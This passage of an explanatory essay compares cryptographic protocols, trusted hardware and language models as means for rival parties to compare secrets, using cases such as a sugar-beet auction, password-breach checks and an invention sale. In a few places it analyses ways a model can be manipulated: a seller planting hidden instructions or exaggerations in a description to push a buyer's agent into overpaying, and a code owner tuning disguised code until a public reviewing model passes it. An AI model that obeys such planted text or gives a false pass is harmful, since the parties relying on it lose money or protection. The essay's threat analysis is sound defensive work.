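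When AgentCrypt performs calculations, the model that handles the database has access to the raw data unless the parties add homomorphic encryption. Two rival firms would have to agree on who runs that model. If the approved tool is a two-party protocol instead, each firm can keep its list on its own computers, and the model only has to start the protocol.

A model can still reveal something by choosing when to request a comparison. If Alice's assistant asks for one only when her firm is planning to enter a new market, Bob will learn about the plan from the request. The firms could run the comparison on the first day of every month instead. They also need something outside the model to enforce any limit on the number of runs, or Bob could ask about one age range at a time.

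### Turning text into fields that a protocol can compare

To compare "young professionals" with "graduates in their first job", two firms can first agree on a list of fields, such as age range, occupation and region, and on the permitted values for each. Each firm then runs a model on its own computer to fill in the fields for the customer groups in its marketing plan, and a protocol compares the results. Bob can't use his text to instruct the model that reads Alice's, just as he can't when a model scores each business plan in a separate run. Alice's model may repeat her secrets in its reasoning, but only on her own machine.

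The protocol can do more than report an overlap. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *BlindStep*, describe one that could find, say, the three shared customer groups worth most to the two firms together. It would work as follows:

1. Each firm gives every customer group an identifier, built from the fields, and a score for its value.
2. A separate protocol for private set intersection, which finds equal entries in two lists without revealing the others, matches the identifiers. The matches stay secret-shared.
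3. BlindStep adds Bob's scores for the matching groups to Alice's score for each group.
4. It selects the K highest totals among N groups, in its simplest version by making N × K secure comparisons.
5. The firms reveal only what they agreed to, such as the names of the top three groups.

If a group has more matches than the agreed maximum, the protocol stops and reveals only that some group exceeded the limit. Ignoring the extra matches could change the ranking.

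Liu and colleagues prove that a semi-honest party learns nothing from steps 3 and 4 beyond some public sizes and the agreed output. The proof covers a single run, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that uses each answer to choose its next question. Separate software must enforce the agreement about what to reveal.

The proof also doesn't cover the work that the firms wanted a model for, which is putting the data into a common format and recognising different descriptions of the same thing. Liu and colleagues assume that somebody has already done this. Their protocol matches only identifiers that are exactly equal. If Alice's model files young professionals under ages 25 to 34 and Bob's files graduates in their first job under 18 to 24, the protocol will correctly report that the two entries differ, and the firms will miss a group they may share.

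Such errors accumulate. If each model fills in a customer group's fields correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the comparison finds a real match only when both models are right, about 90% of the time. The firms can use the same model and prompt and test them beforehand on invented descriptions, but like any test of a model, this only estimates the error rate. A fact that no field records, such as that both firms are pursuing a bankrupt competitor's customers, won't affect the answer.

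Alice can read and correct her own fields before she enters them, but she can't do the same for Bob's. An attestation could show that the agreed model produced his fields from some text, but not that the text was his real marketing plan.

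## Which comparisons can be moved to a model?

Alice and Bob can choose between a protocol, an ordinary program in trusted hardware and a model by asking six questions:

- Can anyone write the function down? If so, a protocol or a program computes it exactly, and a model only adds a chance of error.
- How large is its circuit? A protocol suits small circuits. Trusted hardware copes better with large ones, if both parties trust its maker.
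- How much would one leak cost?
- Does either party gain by cheating? Tests on ordinary inputs are weak evidence about inputs that a dishonest party has picked.
- How often will they repeat the comparison? Each run releases another answer and gives the model another chance to leak.
- What would they do without it?

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) show in *TRUCE* how much circuit size matters. They ran one party's secret language model on another party's secret test questions. With Llama 2 7B, each question took 0.053 seconds on a machine whose owner both sides trusted, 0.054 seconds in trusted hardware and 12.3 seconds under a two-party protocol. The protocol also exchanged about 39 gigabytes per question, which would take five minutes at one gigabit per second. For comparing two 32-bit numbers, the protocol's overhead is too small to matter.

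The more a leak would cost, the more testing a model needs. If a comparison is worth b to Alice and a leak would cost her L, she should accept a leak probability of at most b/L. Running n tests without a leak puts the probability below about 3/n, so she needs roughly 3L/b such tests. For a comparison worth $20,000, she needs 150 tests if a leak would cost $1 million and 15,000 if it would cost $100 million. She needs more if she will use the model repeatedly, because a leak probability of 1 in 1,000 per run grows to almost 10% over 100 runs.

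A model may be worse than a protocol and still better than what people do now, so it matters what they would do without the model. Alice and Bob might otherwise show both plans to a consultant, who could also leak them. But if they wouldn't otherwise compare the plans, using the model creates a new risk.

### Comparisons that cryptography already handles

*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes the Danish sugar-beet auction of January 2008, which drew 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights. Each farmer stated how much he would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The three computing parties added up the secret-shared bids and looked for the price at which supply met demand. Supply rises with the price and demand falls, so they could find that price in about 12 comparisons by repeatedly halving the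 range, as Bob did to find Alice's number. The comparisons revealed nothing beyond the final price, because anyone who knows that price can work out the result of each one.

The organisers had considered letting Danisco or a consultancy handle the bids. Danisco, the only buyer of beets, could have used the bids against the farmers when it renegotiated their contracts. But the auction could not run without Danisco, because it administered those contracts, some of which secured farmers' debts to it. A consultancy would have been very expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on its security rules. None of the three computing parties expected the others to cheat actively, and none wanted responsibility for storing the bids, so they chose protection against semi-honest parties. In a survey, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

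Bogetoft and colleagues say they preferred a protocol to secure hardware because a machine that receives all the bids holds them in readable form, and somebody has to install, update and back up that machine. Danisco and the growers would have had to negotiate over who did that. They would have to negotiate the same thing for a machine that ran a model.

Boston's wage-gap study needs only addition. Each employer adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. The employer sends the disguised total to the university and the random number to an independent third party. Suppose two employers pay their female staff $40 million and $25 million and pick the random numbers 905 million and 310 million. The university receives 945 million and 335 million, which add up to 1,280 million. The third party sends the university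 only the sum of the random numbers, 1,215 million, and the university subtracts this to get the combined payroll of $65 million. The university and the third party could find each employer's total only by pooling their data.

In the 2025 round, which covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, about 11% of the area's workforce, women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Massachusetts has also chosen the university to build the platform for statewide reports, under a law that requires employers with 100 or more staff to submit wage data.

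The most widely used private comparisons are probably password checks, in which a browser or phone uses private set intersection to find out whether a password appears in a list of stolen ones. Google's *Protect your accounts from data breaches with Password Checkup* (2019) describes a service that covered more than 4 billion stolen usernames and passwords at launch. Google had considered trusted hardware but was concerned about its vulnerabilities and side channels. By 2021, the check was running in Android, Chrome and Google's password manager (Google, 2021). Meta (2023) describes a similar system that shows the result only to the user.

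Microsoft's *Password Monitor* describes how the Edge browser checks a user's credentials against a list of stolen ones. The browser and the server first compute a hash of the credentials with a function that only the server knows, without the server seeing the credentials. This stops the user from testing guesses against the stolen list offline. The browser then encrypts the hash homomorphically, the server looks for a match without decrypting it, and the browser decrypts the answer.

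These services deliberately reveal a little more than the answer to save time. Edge sends two bytes of a hash of the username, so the server searches only about 60,000 of 4 billion entries. Apple reveals 15 bits of a hash of the password, which narrows a list of about 1.5 billion to roughly 46,000. These leaks have a fixed, known size, and the designers can work out in advance what somebody could infer from them.

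The functions in all these systems are sums, comparisons and tests for equality, which are easy to write down. To run the Danish auction, a model would have to process about nine million numbers, and one error in a total near the clearing price could change what every farmer paid. If a model leaked one password in a million checks, a billion checks would expose a thousand passwords. A model would make these systems easier to program, but the organisers have already written the software and can reuse it; the Danish auction soon ran a second time.

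### Records that nearly match

Private comparison is harder when two records describe the same thing in different ways. But many of these cases still have an exact rule, because "similar" can mean that a calculated distance is below a threshold.

The company World scans people's eyes to check that nobody registers twice. Two scans of the same eye are never identical, so the company measures how much scans differ. According to *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), its system turns each scan into a code of 12,800 bits, ignores the unreliable bits and counts how many of the rest differ between two codes. The codes match if the share of differing bits is below a threshold. The system also tries 31 slightly rotated versions of each new code to avoid missing a match.

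A multi-party protocol can do all this without showing the codes to any of the computing parties. World's system makes up to 50 million comparisons per second, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that the operators include three universities and that neither of the organisations behind World runs any of the machines.

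Advertisers have a similar problem with customer records. A person may give a shop one email address and a social network another, but give both the same phone number. *PrivacyGo*, by a team at TikTok (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2025), uses a common industry rule that matches records by the most reliable identifier, removes the matches, and tries the next identifier on the rest. The shop then learns its total sales to people who saw an advertisement.

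Running a separate private match for each identifier would leak extra facts, such as that one customer has two accounts. The TikTok protocol hides these facts, and it processed two million records with three identifiers each in about two minutes. Both sides also add dummy records, so the number of matches reveals little about any one person. A dishonest party could leave out the dummies and learn the true number. To prevent this, each party's trusted hardware attests that the party ran the right code. The hardware doesn't need to keep data secret, so attacks that only read its memory wouldn't undermine the protocol, but a stolen attestation key would let a party forge the attestation.

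A model becomes useful when records match only in meaning. Duddu and He give an example in which three parties list the drugs they prescribe and want to know which classes of drug they share:

| Party | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Alice | Warfarin, aspirin |
| Bob | Clopidogrel, naproxen |
| Charlie | Heparin, diclofenac |

Their expected answer is anticoagulants and NSAIDs (a group of painkillers). But clopidogrel is an antiplatelet drug, which prevents clots differently from an anticoagulant, so on a strict reading the three share only NSAIDs. A standard drug classification would settle the question. Each party could look up its own drugs in it, and private set intersection could then find the shared classes exactly.

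No such list exists for many kinds of text. In Duddu and He's test on shared categories of Wikipedia abstracts, their full system scored between 0.64 and 0.69 out of 1 with three small models. Larger models would probably do better, but two banks comparing lists of suspicious accounts should still treat the result as a lead to investigate rather than a finding.

### Four examples without an agreed formula

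Shumailov and colleagues suggest four uses for a model as a third party. They specify the inputs for each use and roughly what the model may output, but they name few ways each use could fail, so readers have to infer the likely failures from how models behave elsewhere.

In the first example, research groups want to know whether they are working on the same problem. Each submits a list of its current projects as text, and the system answers yes or no. The most likely failure is that the model compares the projects at the wrong level of detail. If one group writes "protein design" and the other "a faster method for designing enzymes", they may be direct rivals or have almost nothing in common. The groups could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on a few examples of what counts as overlap. Shumailov and colleagues also let the models stop if they can't agree, so there is a third possible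 result.

Of the four examples, this one suits a model best. Nobody can write the rule for the comparison, the groups would compare their lists only occasionally, and a group whose list leaked would usually lose a head start rather than a business. Without the model, senior researchers would have to describe their plans to each other, or both groups might discover an overlap only when one of them publishes. The system should still limit the number of projects and runs, so that neither group can test many guesses about the other's work.

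In the second example, a regulator wants to audit whether a company stores its customers' data safely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. The model gets read-only access to the company's code and database. It may answer only yes or no when asked whether the way the data is stored would endanger customers after a break-in.

The company being audited gains by cheating, and the most likely failure is that it shows the model a cleaned-up copy of its system. An attestation can prove which code the model read, but not that the company serves its customers with the same code. Duddu and He mention πCreds, which runs a language model in trusted hardware on authenticated documents. An audit would need similar evidence that the code and the database were genuine.

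Part of the audit doesn't need a model. A program can check whether a company stores passwords unencrypted by opening an account with a known password and searching the database for it. For the broader question, the regulator could use the model to decide which companies a human inspector should visit. Wrongly selecting a company would lead to one unnecessary visit. If the model missed a company that should be visited, this would do little harm as long as the regulator kept inspecting some companies at random.

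The third example concerns damage to rented business premises. A model examines each day's camera recordings and alerts the landlord and the tenant only if it finds severe damage. The most likely failure is a false alarm, because the check runs every day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenant has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A landlord with 100 premises would get about 36 false alarms a year. If one of the 100 suffered severe damage that year, nearly all the alarms would be false.

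The recordings also threaten the tenant's privacy more than the answer does, because the camera and whatever stores the footage until evening would contain everything the tenant wanted to hide. One photograph of the empty premises after closing would show most kinds of damage and much less of the tenant's business. Landlords already manage with deposits and occasional inspections, so daily monitoring by a model would be only a modest improvement for them.

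The last example is a review of private code. A user wants to know what a program in trusted hardware will do with their data, but the owner keeps part of the code secret. A publicly available model reads that part inside the hardware and checks it against the user's concerns, such as whether the program writes personal data to disk. The natural output is a pass or fail, which becomes part of the attestation.

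The most likely failure is that the model passes code its owner has disguised. Because the model is public, the owner can rewrite the code and test it privately until it passes. Everyone who uses the program then relies on the same wrong result. The user gets what Shumailov and colleagues call a "soft guarantee". The review could catch accidental faults, and it is better than taking the owner's word. If a user can state a requirement precisely, the owner could instead supply a machine-checked proof that the code meets it.

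### Selling an invention without giving it away

In the scheme of Stephenson and colleagues, AI agents for a buyer and a seller examine an invention and bargain over it inside trusted hardware. Around 1960, the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow described the problem that a buyer who has seen an invention no longer needs to pay for it. The scheme is meant to solve this problem. Let ω be the invention's value if the two sides cooperate, and let αω be what the seller could earn alone, where α is at most 1. If the buyer can't be trusted, the seller reveals nothing and earns αω, and the buyer earns nothing.

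The agents agree on a price that splits the gain from cooperating equally:

price = αω + (ω − αω)/2 = (1 + α)ω/2.

If the invention is worth $10 million with the buyer's help and $4 million without it, the price is $7 million, and each side is $3 million better off than without a deal.

If both agents accept, the environment releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either refuses or time runs out, it deletes everything. An ordinary program can enforce this rule, and only judging what the invention is worth requires a model.

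Stephenson and colleagues consider having the seller use cryptography to prove facts about the invention without revealing it, but they object that the buyer may not know which facts to ask for. A buyer who receives proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel may think it is a forklift and find out after paying that it is an elephant. Some facts are also valuable by themselves, because a rival who learns that something is possible knows it is worth trying.

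The scheme is safe only if nobody profits from breaking the hardware. The seller therefore divides the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. Let q be the probability that somebody catches them and C the penalty each would then pay. Each colluder's share of the secret is worth ω/k, so colluding doesn't pay if

(1 − q) · ω/k ≤ q · C, which means that ω ≤ k · q · C/(1 − q).

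Stephenson and colleagues give an example in which any three of five providers can together read the secret. A single breach has a 0.5% chance of detection. They assume that conspiracies are easier to spot, so they raise the chance of escaping detection to the power of 3². The chance of detecting a three-provider conspiracy is then q = 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%, and the secret's value must stay below 0.138 · C. They estimate C at $7.5 billion by assuming that a provider caught cheating would lose its entire trusted hardware business, which puts the limit at about $1 billion. A seller with a more valuable invention would reveal only a part worth less than the limit.

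They admit that these assumptions are somewhat ad hoc, and the limit is sensitive to them. If the three breaches had independent chances of detection, q would be 1.5% and the limit about $340 million. With a single provider, the limit would be about $38 million. They also set the penalty as if the provider itself were the attacker. Three technicians, one at each of three providers, might have only $2 million each to lose. With the original detection probability, the risk of being caught would deter them only from stealing secrets worth less than about $280,000. Since researchers have extracted attestation keys with equipment that costs less than $1,000, the technicians may be the greater danger.

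The agents can also misjudge the invention. Suppose an invention is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $10 million, and the agreed price is 60% of its value. The buyer's agent makes random errors in its offers, and the seller's agent rejects any offer that is too low. Without a spending limit, the buyer can expect to make money only if the errors stay below $4 million. With a limit of $6 million per purchase, the errors can be as large as $6 million.

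But a dishonest seller can deliberately mislead the buyer's agent, because the seller writes the description the agent reads and can fill it with exaggerations or hidden instructions. If such descriptions always persuaded the agent to pay the full $6 million for inventions worth $5 million on average, the buyer would lose an average of $1 million per purchase. Sellers with worthless ideas would then have a strong incentive to take part, and the average loss could approach $6 million.

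This case does badly on two of the six questions, since the seller could lose the whole invention in a leak and both sides can gain by cheating. The best argument for using a model anyway is that many inventors would otherwise never get a deal. Stephenson and colleagues cite a study of 1,600 start-ups by Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver, who found that many partnerships with investors don't form because founders fear imitation. A small company with an invention worth $100,000 might reasonably accept the risk, but the owner of a billion-dollar secret should be much more careful.

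### Has a model served as a third party in practice?

Duddu and He describe their 2026 system as the first implementation of this kind of private computation method, but they tested it on public datasets, not on real rivals' secrets. *Auditor in a box* is also a prototype. Google's system for the Recorder app summarises many users' data for one company and doesn't settle a question between two parties. There seems to be no public account of two parties who distrusted each other giving a model their real secrets and acting on its answer, although companies may have tried this without publishing it.

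Protocols have therefore been in practical use for many years, while the case for a model still rests on experiments. The table below shows how well the three methods suit each task.

| Task | Protocol | Ordinary program in trusted hardware | Model in trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two fortunes is larger | Best choice, at about 8.7 kilobytes | Good if both trust the chip's maker | No benefit |
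| Sugar-beet auction | In use from 2008 | Possible, but one machine holds every bid | No benefit, and a risk of a wrong price |
| Wage gap | In use in Boston | Possible | No benefit |
| Stolen passwords | In use in major browsers | Possible, but Google chose a protocol | No benefit |
| Iris codes | In use, with several computing parties | Possible | No benefit |
| Customer records with several identifiers | Two million records in about two minutes | Good if both trust the chip's maker | Useful only for tidying each side's records first |
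| Categories shared by lists of free text | Exact if a standard classification exists | The same | Useful for finding leads if no classification exists |
| Overlap between research projects | No rule to compute | No rule to compute | Worth trying, with few runs and a one-word answer |
| Regulator's audit | Impractical for a whole system | Good for narrow checks, such as unencrypted passwords | Useful for choosing which companies to inspect |
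| Damage to rented premises | Impractical for video | Can detect changes but not judge how serious they are | Possible, if a person checks every alarm |
| Review of private code | Can prove precisely stated properties | Can run standard code checks | Useful against accidents, weak against a dishonest owner |
| Sale of an invention | Can prove chosen facts about it | Can enforce the release-or-delete rule | Needed to judge its value, with limits on the price and the secret's worth |
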